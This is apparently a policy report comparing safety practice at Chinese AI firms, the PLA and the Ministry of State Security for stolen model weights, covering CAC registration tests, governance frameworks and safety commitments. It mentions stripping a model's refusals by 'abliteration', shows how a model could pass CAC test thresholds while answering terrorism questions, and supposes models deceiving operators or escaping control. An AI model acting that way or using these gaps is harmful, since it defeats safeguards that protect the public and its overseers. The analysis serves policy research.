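# Safety practice at China's leading AI firms compared with the People's Liberation Army and the Ministry of State Security

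## The organizations compared and what care with an AI model means

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model on suitable hardware. If a Chinese state body stole the weights of one of the most capable American models, a commercial developer such as Zhipu, Alibaba or Baidu might end up running them. So might an institute of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, or the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. Would one of these organizations handle the same file more carefully than another, and by how much?

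"Recipient" here means the organization that runs the stolen model, which may not be the one that stole it. A hacking unit could keep the model for its own use or pass it to a company with more chips and better engineers. Nobody outside the Chinese state knows which it would do.

### What a thief gets

Commercial chatbots have two kinds of protection against misuse. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a nerve agent, and this training is stored in the model's weights. The developer also runs safeguards on its own servers. Filters scan questions and answers, account checks tie use to a person or a company, and staff review the traffic for signs of abuse. A thief who copies the weights gets the trained refusals but not the safeguards on the servers.

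The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes the same distinction between "model-level" and "system-level" safeguards. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI measured the full capabilities of several American models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, by running versions with the system-level safeguards off and the trained refusals still in place. A thief who stole a model would at first have it in roughly this state.

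Whoever receives a stolen model can choose whether to keep its refusals. CAISI notes that anyone who runs a model on their own machines can get around its safeguards, and can remove its refusals through "abliteration", which alters the model so that it stops declining requests. CAISI is describing open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, but the same is true of stolen weights.

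Someone who steals a model also lacks some of the developer's know-how. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on mathematics tests when CAISI ran it without a prompt that Zhipu had supplied. Anyone who obtains a model without the developer's help would have to find such settings by trial and error. The developer, meanwhile, can no longer fix flaws in the stolen copy, suspend its users or see what the model is doing.

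### The firms

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in Beijing in 2019. Its official name is Knowledge Atlas Technology and its overseas brand is Z.ai, according to Qi's *China’s Zhipu AI launches US$560 million share sale*. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. CAISI put its market value at about $65 billion by July and its 2025 revenue at $105 million. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The US government has restricted Zhipu's access to American technology since January 2025 over alleged work with the Chinese military, according to eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO*.

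Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud-computing group many times Zhipu's size. Its Qwen team builds the Qwen models and publishes many of them as open weights.

Baidu runs China's best-known search engine and develops the Ernie models. Like Alibaba, it also has businesses outside AI, which a scandal over a model could hurt.

Three more developers serve as comparison cases. DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up whose open-weight R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025. Moonshot, another start-up, makes the Kimi models. Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, trains the Hunyuan models.

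The term "national champion", often used for such companies, fits them loosely. It means a firm that the state favours or relies on in a strategic industry. Zhipu has the best claim to state favour. Beijing's state-owned capital was among the eleven cornerstone investors in its share sale, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). But insurance funds and ordinary investors also bought shares, and in July 2026 the company raised about another $4 billion on the Hong Kong exchange, as its lawyers at Linklaters (2026) announced. Zhipu therefore has many shareholders to satisfy as well as officials.

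The case for calling Alibaba and Baidu champions rests more on the state's reliance on them. Both helped to draft the national standard for generative AI services, but so did DeepSeek and some three dozen other organizations, so this does little to set them apart. Haver (2025), in *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, judged that the PLA and the defence industry had also "very likely" built intelligence tools on models from Zhipu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, among others. The basis for calling Moonshot a champion is thin. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* described the July 2026 launch of the firm's Kimi K3 model as "seemingly coordinated" with that state-backed event.

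If "leading" meant the military's regular suppliers, it would describe different companies. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that eleven of the fifteen organizations that won the most AI-related military contracts were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group was among the top winners. A state body that wanted to give stolen model weights to an organization might well consider one of these before Zhipu.

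### The army and the ministry

The PLA answers to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) describes how reforms from 2015 onward reorganized the PLA's research. The Science and Technology Commission, whose task is to drive innovation, moved out of the old armaments department and now reports directly to the Central Military Commission. The Science and Technology Commission seems more likely to sponsor work on a stolen model than to use one daily.

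The Academy of Military Sciences has orders to combine new technologies with new ways of fighting, and its staff have experience with the weights of models developed elsewhere. Haver reports that in 2024, academy researchers and colleagues at two civilian universities described how they had adapted Llama 13B, a model from the American company Meta, for military intelligence from public sources.

The National University of Defense Technology educates officers and engineers and does its own research, including on AI and intelligence. In 2025 its Information and Communications College became part of a new university for one of the PLA's youngest branches.

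That branch, the Information Support Force, was formed when the PLA dissolved the Strategic Support Force on 19 April 2024. The old force had put space, cyber and electronic warfare under a single commander. The PLA divided its work among an Aerospace Force, a Cyberspace Force and the Information Support Force, all directly under the Central Military Commission. The Takshashila Institution's *New Frontiers in China’s Military Organisation* (2025) treats the merger as a failed experiment in which units went on working in separate silos. The Cyberspace Force inherited the hackers, so it is the PLA branch most likely to steal AI models. The Information Support Force looks after the networks and data that a military model would rely on.

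The MSS dates from 1983, when the leadership merged the police ministry's counter-intelligence arm with the Party's investigation department. It spies abroad, hunts foreign spies at home and watches for political threats. It works through bureaus in the provinces and below, and for decades local authorities had a large say over those bureaus' staff and budgets. *Counter-Espionage and State Security* (Greitens, 2025) explains that reforms in 2016–17 moved that power up the ministry's hierarchy. A provincial bureau that obtained a frontier model today would probably have less freedom to decide what to do with it than it would have had ten years ago. Analysts whom Greitens cites think that hacking groups tied to the MSS have likely overtaken the PLA's in sophistication and breadth. If so, the ministry is at least as plausible a suspect as the army in the theft of a model.

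### Four kinds of care

In this report, care means what an operator does to prevent harm from a model. It has four parts, and an organization can be good at one and very poor at another.

Testing before use means finding out what the model can do, and where it fails, before anyone depends on it. A recipient of stolen weights has more reason to test than the original developer had, because it did not train the model and may have none of the developer's test records. The weights may also contain backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves. Chinese service providers should check their models for backdoors regularly under the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the national standard that Alibaba and Baidu helped draft. Weights stolen from a foreign rival should be checked at least as carefully.

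Misuse safeguards are the refusals, filters and account checks meant to stop people from using a model for serious harm. Their purpose depends on the users. A public chatbot serves millions of strangers, some of them malicious, whereas an intelligence unit might admit only a few dozen cleared analysts. The unit may also want help with tasks that a firm tries to block, such as breaking into foreign networks, which Baidu treats as misuse but which is part of the MSS's work. The ministry would therefore have reason to remove a stolen model's refusals on hacking, and careful officers might do so as readily as careless ones.

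The third part is watching for loss of control, which occurs when an AI system acts outside what its operators intend and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. This involves logging what the model does, limiting the systems it can reach, and giving a person the authority to shut it down. The recipients' interests differ less here, because a general who wants to use a model against an enemy does not want it to act on its own any more than a company does.

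Custody of a model's weights means controlling who can copy them. A firm that publishes its weights gives up custody by choice and cannot recover the copies if it later changes its mind. An intelligence service is practiced at keeping secrets and would presumably guard stolen weights, if only to hide the theft. Good custody keeps a dangerous model away from criminals and terrorists, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what else the holder does with it.

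### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. In English, "AI safety" tends to suggest accidents and systems that run out of control, while "AI security" suggests attackers. In a Chinese text, AI *anquan* may mean either of these, or keeping forbidden political content off the internet. Sheehan (2024) warned in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that this ambiguity often blurs extreme risks with cybersecurity and censorship.

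The national standard shows how hard *anquan* is to define. Its Chinese drafters used "basic security requirements" in their English title, but CSET's translators preferred "safety" because they read the text as dealing mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems. An appendix lists 31 risks, starting with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. Harm to the national image and separatism follow soon after, while discrimination, stolen trade secrets, invasions of privacy and unreliable answers come further down. Neither loss of control nor help with biological or chemical weapons has its own entry. Since the standard supports the registration of public AI services with the Cyberspace Administration of China, a firm can do a great deal of officially required *anquan* work without addressing either risk.

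Analysts disagree about how far the official idea has moved. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) sharply attacks the belief that Chinese and Western views are converging, and criticizes Sheehan among others. It argues that political security comes first in the rules developers must actually meet. Sheehan relies on a different kind of document, in which the Party leadership called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. That passage appears in a section on public safety, near food, drugs and biosecurity, while AI-generated content comes up elsewhere. Sheehan reasonably took it to refer to large-scale physical dangers.

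The two positions are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) themselves say that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules. Concern about loss of control and weapons of mass destruction also looks real to them, but they find it in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. That framework is not binding, although they expect parts of it to become standards.

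"Controllable", another common term in Chinese AI policy, is also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in the DigiChina forum that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xi was less ambiguous in his July 2026 speech, which contained his first known mention of "loss of control" as a risk specific to AI. Arcesati still doubts that China's leaders mean the same thing by it as safety researchers abroad.

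For the MSS, *anquan* has a further sense. The ministry's Chinese name is *Guojia Anquan Bu*, and *guojia anquan* is translated as either "state security" or "national security". Decoding China's *Security* defines the term as the protection of the Party's rule from threats at home and abroad. An MSS officer who promised to run a stolen model with full regard for *anquan* might mean only that it would never leak or embarrass the Party. That promise would cover custody and perhaps some filtering of answers, but not testing.

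### Who publishes and who does not

The firms publish model weights, technical reports and prospectuses for share offerings, and outsiders can test an open-weight model without asking permission. For example, Zhipu reported no results of its own on GLM-5.2's cyber capability or safeguards, but CAISI downloaded the model and found that it had some safeguards, with a large gap. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building software exploits.

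No outsider can run that check on a model inside the PLA, so researchers rely on what the army reveals. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 requests for proposal from 2023 and 2024, in which the PLA describes what it wants and invites bids. The collection contains no classified documents, and the originals are no longer online, so other scholars cannot easily check the paper's interpretations. More fundamentally, a request shows what the PLA wanted but gives little evidence of how hard anyone tried to make the product fail after it was delivered.

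Journal articles give a closer view of what military people think. Bresnick read 130 of them and concentrated on 59 that discuss obstacles to military AI, 20 of which had authors from the PLA or its academies. These authors may not know about the newest systems or may lack permission to write about them, and censors can remove whole publications. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick also counted recommendations for improvement as signs of a present weakness. This is sensible but relies heavily on interpretation. Contractors' claims need the opposite correction because, as Haver warns, companies have reason to exaggerate how well their products work.

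The MSS discloses even less. Greitens counts it among the most secretive agencies in China. It has had a public social media account since July 2023, which it uses to warn citizens about foreign spies and defend the anti-espionage law, but these posts don't explain how it tests software.

An organization's silence about safety testing is stronger evidence of neglect if a careful organization would be likely to publish its results. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that an organization tests its models properly, and that those that don't never publish results. If a careful firm would publish half the time, a firm's silence lowers the chance that it is careful to 33%. If a careful intelligence service would publish one time in a hundred, its silence lowers the chance only to 49.7%. Zhipu's silence is therefore some evidence of neglect, while silence from the Ministry of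 State Security is hardly evidence at all, and it is no reason to believe that the ministry is diligent in secret.

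## Registration with the Cyberspace Administration of China and where the rules stop

A Chinese company that offers a chatbot to the public must first register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. This is the most direct legal pressure on a firm to test a model before people use it. The CAC and six other agencies introduced the requirement in July 2023 in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), available in translation from AGORA. Officials call the procedure *beian* ("putting on record"), which sounds milder than licensing, but the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert classes it with authorisation and licensing in its *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*.

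### From the algorithm filing to a published number

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. An April 2023 draft would have required every provider of a service to the public to apply for an assessment (Library of Congress, 2023). The final wording is narrower, but it would be hard to argue that it excludes a general chatbot that discusses the news with anyone.

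How a company registers depends on whose model it uses. If its product only calls a model already on the register, it needs just a simpler registration with the local CAC office. A company with its own model must file the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative AI service with the CAC's office in its province. The lawyers Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) call this "dual filing" in *Cybersecurity 2026*.

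The company largely runs its own security assessment. It can test the model itself or hire an outside body, and then it writes a report. The best public guide to that report is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. It comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC's guidance. For each provision, the company records a verdict ("conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable") and attaches its evidence. The company's legal representative, the head of the assessment and the person who checked that the service is legal all sign the report.

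A company that fails a provision can still argue that some other measure has the same effect, or submit a plan for meeting the requirement later. Its overall result then becomes "partially met". TC260-003 contains no rule on whether a partial result is good enough, which leaves officials a lot of discretion.

The finished file goes to the provincial office. Shanghai's office issued its procedure for accepting filings on 30 April 2024 (Mok, 2024, *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). A guide from the vendor Tech Jacks Solutions, a weak source, claims that companies always consult their provincial office informally before submitting anything, although no regulation requires it. If so, much of the bargaining over a model's behaviour happens before there is a file to inspect.

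The filing is complete only when the national CAC accepts it. The CAC then publishes the model's name, the company, its region and a registration number, according to DataGuidance's *CAC announces the release of registered information on generative AI services*. An app's operator must display the model's name and registration number prominently or on the app's product page.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the full filing and 955 applications had completed the simpler registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). There were 302 full filings at the end of 2024 and 748 a year later, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) for the later figure. The CAC added 133 in September and October 2026, or more than two a day. At that pace officials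 can read a company's test report, but they probably can't repeat many of the tests in it.

Every firm in this comparison has registered services with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The first consolidated list of 117 services included models from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and Moonshot, and DeepSeek's services are also on the register, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*.

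Registration also brings continuing duties. Under Article 19, a provider must cooperate with inspectors and explain its training data and algorithms to them. Article 21 refers most violations to older laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws are silent, officials can issue a warning or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The CAC uses its powers. Merits & Tree's *AI Monthly* (2026), a law firm newsletter, reports that the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses in AI applications dealt with more than 14,000 products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. The second figure suggests that inspectors were looking for illegal content.

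### What a firm must show to register a chatbot

A Beijing company that has trained a model and wants to offer it as a phone chatbot will build its test file around GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). This national standard lists 31 risks, grew out of TC260-003 and took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended rather than compulsory, but it exists to support registration, and a company that ignored it would have little to show the CAC.

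The company starts with its training data. Staff check at least 4,000 items by hand, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. Software checks at least a tenth of all the data, with a pass mark of 98%. If more than 5% of the material from any source is "illegal and unhealthy", the company must not use that source. (A firm running someone else's weights would have no training data to sample.)

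Next come the questions put to the model. The company writes these itself and should update them at least once a month.

| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people, 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
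| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The bank of 2,000 questions must include at least 50 on each of the 17 risks that concern discrimination or political and other banned content. It must also include at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks, such as stolen trade secrets or invasions of privacy. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes.

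The questions that the model should answer are meant to stop a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything awkward. They must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", along with ordinary subjects such as health and gender. A chatbot that changes the subject whenever someone mentions the Party would therefore fail. The company has to train it to discuss the Party acceptably, which is harder than training it to refuse.

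The rest of the file is mostly records showing that the company checks the model for backdoors, watches for attacks on it, keeps the training computers separate from those that serve users, handles complaints, and employs enough people to monitor the service. The company also needs a rule for suspending users who repeatedly enter illegal material. TC260-003 set the limit at three times in a row or five times in a day, but the 2025 standard lets each company choose its own.

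Some of this work may rarely be done in practice. CNR's *What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026) reports that Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, acknowledged in September 2026 that there was still no regular professional testing for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, or of the strength of safeguards, and that it was urgently needed. CSET's introduction to its translation of the standard also questions how far the stricter provisions can be enforced when Chinese developers compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

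### Which dangers the tests would detect

Suppose the new chatbot is good at writing malicious code, knows enough chemistry and biology to help a terrorist, and sometimes deceives its operators during long tasks. How much of this would the company learn from its registration tests?

It might learn something about the malicious code, but only if it chose to ask. None of the 31 risks specifically covers help with hacking. A conscientious tester could put it under "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", the last item on the political list. The standard's cybersecurity content mostly concerns attacks on the chatbot, not attacks that a user carries out with its help. The obvious test question, a blunt request for a virus, is also easy for a model to refuse. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 refused most such requests in CAISI's tests but not the exploit-building tasks. A model like that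 could do well on a bank of blunt questions.

Much the same is true of biological and chemical weapons. The nearest entry is the promotion of terrorism or extremism, and a tester could write questions about nerve agents under it. But testers check whether an answer contains forbidden content. Nobody has to find out whether the model's advice would work, or whether it would get a novice past a step they couldn't manage alone.

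The pass marks are a further weakness, because they apply to all the risks together. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model that gave dangerous answers to all 25 and safe answers to the rest would score about 97.5% and pass easily. The refusal test is stricter, but not by enough. If 20 of its 500 questions concern terrorism, a sample of 300 will contain about 12. A model that answered all 12 and refused the rest would have refused 96%, one point above the pass mark. A real official who noticed the pattern would no doubt object, but would have no grounds to do so under the pass marks.

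The tests would not detect loss of control, because they examine single answers and a model would escape its operators through a series of actions, usually with access to tools and other computers. The checks for backdoors address a different problem.

Section 4 of TC260-003 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans or copy or modify itself, and to focus on AI's possible use for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. Zhipu, Alibaba and Baidu helped write the document. But the assessment covered only sections 5 to 8, so companies did not have to report on section 4. The 2025 standard omits the warning. Perhaps TC260 had decided by then that such risks belonged in its separate governance framework, which has no pass marks.

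One provision of the Interim Measures, Article 14, covers misuse of any kind. It requires a provider that discovers a user doing something illegal to act, for example by warning or suspending the user, and to keep records and report the matter to the authorities. A firm that caught a customer breaking into computers or making nerve agents would therefore have a clear duty to act, but it has no duty to find out beforehand how much its model could help with either.

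Sheehan and Singer describe a growing number of Chinese organizations that test models for more extreme risks, and some firms have made voluntary safety commitments. Neither the standard nor the Interim Measures makes registration depend on such tests or commitments.

### Models that the public never uses

The Interim Measures apply to services for "the public" in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, research institutions, industry associations and similar bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads this as excluding research and internal applications from the Measures.

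A company can therefore run a very capable model on its own premises for its own engineers without doing any of the tests above or telling the CAC. The same is true of a service offered only to customers abroad. It is less clear whether the rules cover publishing a model's weights. Article 22 defines a provider broadly enough to include anyone who offers a service through a programming interface "and other means", but the Measures do not mention open weights, and a file that people download and run themselves is not obviously a service.

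The Article 2 exemption doesn't name the PLA or the MSS, though its list ends with "etc." and could be read to include them. They don't need the exemption, because the opening sentence of Article 2 already limits the Measures to services for the public, and a body that offers no such service isn't covered. The exemption only makes this explicit for the companies and universities most likely to worry about it.

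If the MSS launched a chatbot for citizens to report spies, it would in principle have to register, because Article 22 defines providers as "organizations and individuals", with no exception for state bodies. It is unclear whether the CAC would inspect the ministry like any other applicant. The seven agencies that issued the Measures include the police ministry but not the MSS, and none of them commands the PLA.

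China's other AI rules also cover services that companies offer to users. *A Panorama of China's AI Regulation* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) reports that the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms apply to services that push information to users, and that the 2023 rules on "deep synthesis" apply to internet services that generate text, voices or images. Rules in force since July 2026 cover human-like interactive services offered to users. None of these governs a model that soldiers or intelligence officers use among themselves. The PLA and the MSS may well have unpublished internal rules on AI, but no published AI regulation requires them to test a model before they use it.

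The law mainly distinguishes public services from everything else, rather than firms from soldiers or spies. If Zhipu put a stolen model into its chatbot, it would have legal duties and would immediately breach one, since Article 7 requires models to come from lawful sources. If it used the model only to help its own researchers, it would not have to register it, just as the PLA would not.

### The guidelines for government departments

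One document does deal with AI inside the state. In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, issued the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*. They are for government departments at all levels, and their suggested uses include answering citizens' questions, drafting documents, analysing drone video and helping law enforcement officers assemble cases.

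For common tasks such as drafting, departments should adopt only market-tested products that the CAC has registered. For specialized work, including law enforcement, they may train their own models. Governments at the county level and below should in principle use the systems of the level above. The planners seem to worry about waste as much as danger, since the guidelines also warn at length against duplicated projects and the "blind pursuit" of technological leadership.

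Even so, a department that followed the guidelines would take more care than the Interim Measures require of a private company with an in-house model. It would test the model, its settings and the data connected to it before launch, and look for vulnerabilities. It would check users' identities, audit the logs regularly, and prepare for attacks and emergencies. The model would stay in a "supportive" role, assisting officials without replacing their judgment. But the guidelines do not list help with weapons or loss of control among their concerns. They even encourage departments to explore AI agents, which act on their own for longer than chatbots do.

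By their own terms, they are a "work orientation and basic reference", and they set no penalties. An official who ignored them might get into trouble with a superior, but not with a court. They do repeat one duty that binds departments anyway, which is to comply with the Interim Measures when offering an AI service.

The guidelines do not mention the PLA, which is not a government department. The MSS is a ministry, so on a plain reading the guidelines apply to it, at least for its office work. But most intelligence work takes place on classified systems, and for those the guidelines only call for steady progress under the requirements of the national secrecy authority. Because that authority exists to prevent leaks, its rules would tend to make the MSS guard a model's weights closely, but there is no particular reason to expect those rules to cover what the model might do when an analyst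 gives it a task.

### How official concern has widened

The registration tests are a dated guide to Chinese officials' concerns. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has published each September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance, covers those concerns more fully. The first version already included a scenario in which a future AI acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

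Version 2.0, from 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence before all this happens, and made "preventing loss of control" one of the framework's principles. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the shift a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website. The new version was also more practical. Sheehan and Singer point to its proposals for "circuit breakers" that would stop a system in an emergency, and for removing sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from training data. Version 2.0 also warned that open-weight models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but its only remedy was better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer found this unsatisfying.

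TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. The preface says AI is already showing a self-accelerating trend, in which models improve themselves, and leaves open whether the speed and direction of this trend will outrun human control. It also predicts that AI will make cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. An appendix, about fourteen pages long in the English version, covers only the risks of AI agents. The opening principles still make promoting AI innovation the first task.

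According to CNR, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies told reporters that the new framework also combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. If the CAC applied this to registration, a company would have to rely less on its own question bank.

President Xi Jinping gave these ideas much greater weight in his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. He mentioned loss of control and told officials to watch for both "inherent" risks, which arise within the AI itself, and "secondary" risks, which arise from its effects. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, saw a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". Lu thinks it happened because Chinese officials can no longer treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem, as they could when those models lagged behind American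 ones. Lu also thinks that China still imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves.

### Which of these are binding

Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, only laws, regulations and formal departmental rules can create penalties. The Interim Measures qualify as a departmental rule, but the governance framework does not, and its version 3.0 comes from the same committee in the same form as the non-binding 2.0. In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies also issued guidelines on AI agents. Under these, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines are more specific than the framework, but they cannot create penalties either. A speech by Xi has no legal force of its own, though few Chinese regulators would ignore one.

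Such documents can still turn into obligations. Within four months of releasing the first framework, TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards were in force by autumn 2025. Those that Sheehan and Singer mention covered the labelling of AI-generated content. Labelling is easier to standardize than loss of control, and it serves the CAC's traditional interest in what people see online. Ten days after version 2.0 appeared, TC260 also invited organizations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks.

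In his speech, Xi called for new AI laws, systems to monitor risks, and emergency procedures. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks the most likely early results are more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. That would fill the largest gap in the registration tests. No such change was visible by 20 November 2026, when the Cyberspace Administration of China announced its latest batch of filings and still cited the Interim Measures as their basis.

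A general AI law is further away. Merits & Tree reports that the National Development and Reform Commission pledged in July 2026 to speed up the legislative process. In August a Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its "research" into broader AI legislation, a word that does not suggest a vote is close. Whether the law would cover a stolen model would depend mainly on its scope clause. If the drafters copy Article 2 of the Interim Measures, the law would not cover a model that stays inside a company, a military unit or a ministry, however demanding its other provisions.

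Export rules on AI models were also unsettled that summer. Rebecca Arcesati, in the DigiChina forum, cited media reports that China might restrict foreign access to its open models. She could not tell whether the motive was fear of what the models might do or of losing Chinese know-how. Xi had just repeated his support for open-source AI, so a broad ban looked unlikely at the time. A restriction would most affect firms that publish their weights, such as Zhipu and Alibaba, and would have little effect on the MSS, which has no wish to export a model it has stolen.

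## Public safety commitments and what the firms disclose

Some Chinese companies have promised to look for dangers that registration does not cover, such as AI helping people build weapons or humans losing control of AI. Signing a promise takes little effort, so what a firm has published since is better evidence that it takes these dangers seriously.

### Three sets of promises

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments for the most capable models. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the commitments encourage developers to set red lines for worrying capabilities in advance and to plan what to do if a model crosses one. Signatories also undertake not to develop or release a model if they cannot keep its risks below their own thresholds. They agreed to publish these thresholds and plans in a safety framework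 by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Because each company chooses its own thresholds, a lax company could comply by setting them very high, though it would have to publish them.

Zhipu was the only leading Chinese developer to sign in Seoul. The organizers had approached other Chinese firms, and the Carnegie Endowment warns against assuming that those firms lacked interest.

In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released safety commitments with 17 signatories, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek. The alliance belongs to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank. The commitments closely mirror those made in Seoul, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. They include setting up safety teams, "red-teaming" models (attacking them to find weaknesses) and being more open about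 them.

In July 2025 the same promises reappeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, under the name of the new China AI Safety and Development Association. The new version put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and preventing extreme risks. DeepSeek did not join this round, and its reasons are not public.

Nobody checks whether the signatories do what they promised. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association mainly represents China abroad, although it calls itself China's counterpart to the government institutes that test AI models in Britain and the United States. It is a network of existing institutions that isn't set up to test models itself, and its exact relationship to the government is unclear. The same researchers write in AI Frontiers that it had no dedicated staff or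 budget. Some members, such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models, but a firm that broke its promises would face no penalty from the association.

### Which promises the firms have kept

Zhipu broke its Seoul commitment to publish a safety framework by February 2025, which is the easiest of the commitments to check. It still had no framework in June 2026, when researchers gathered evidence for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral, a French developer that also signed in Seoul, has no framework either. AI Frontiers called compliance "patchy" worldwide, but found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments.

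Zhipu told a survey of developers that it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, safe and under control. It preferred not to release the plan because its models had not yet reached that level, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Such a plan is most useful if published before the model exists, because outsiders can then point out its flaws in time. Zhipu could also have drawn on the detailed framework for managing frontier risks that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025.

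Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments, so it is fairer to judge it by the Industry Alliance's list. It seems to have kept the promise about safety teams. The Future of Life Institute says the Qwen team works on model safety alongside Alibaba's own security team. Reviewers also credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about "misalignment propensity", or how readily its models act against their operators' intentions. They found little or nothing of substance to assess on tests for dangerous capabilities.

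Baidu is the hardest of the three to judge. It did not sign the safety commitments made in Seoul. The Future of Life Institute does not grade it either, so its safety teams, policies and tests have had no comparable outside review.

According to the Future of Life Institute, four American firms (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Outsiders could see these changes because the original pledges were public, whereas Zhipu could loosen its internal plan without anyone outside the company knowing.

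### How the AI Safety Index grades the firms

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Its July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 from public documents and a 35-question company survey. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then graded the firms, each in the domains that suited their expertise. They included Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing.

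The reviewers could weight the indicators within a domain as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0. Anthropic scored highest, so its grades are a useful point of comparison for the other firms.

| Domain | Z.ai (Zhipu) | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
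| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| **Overall** | **D- (0.88)** | **D- (0.87)** | **F (0.47)** | **C+ (2.66)** |

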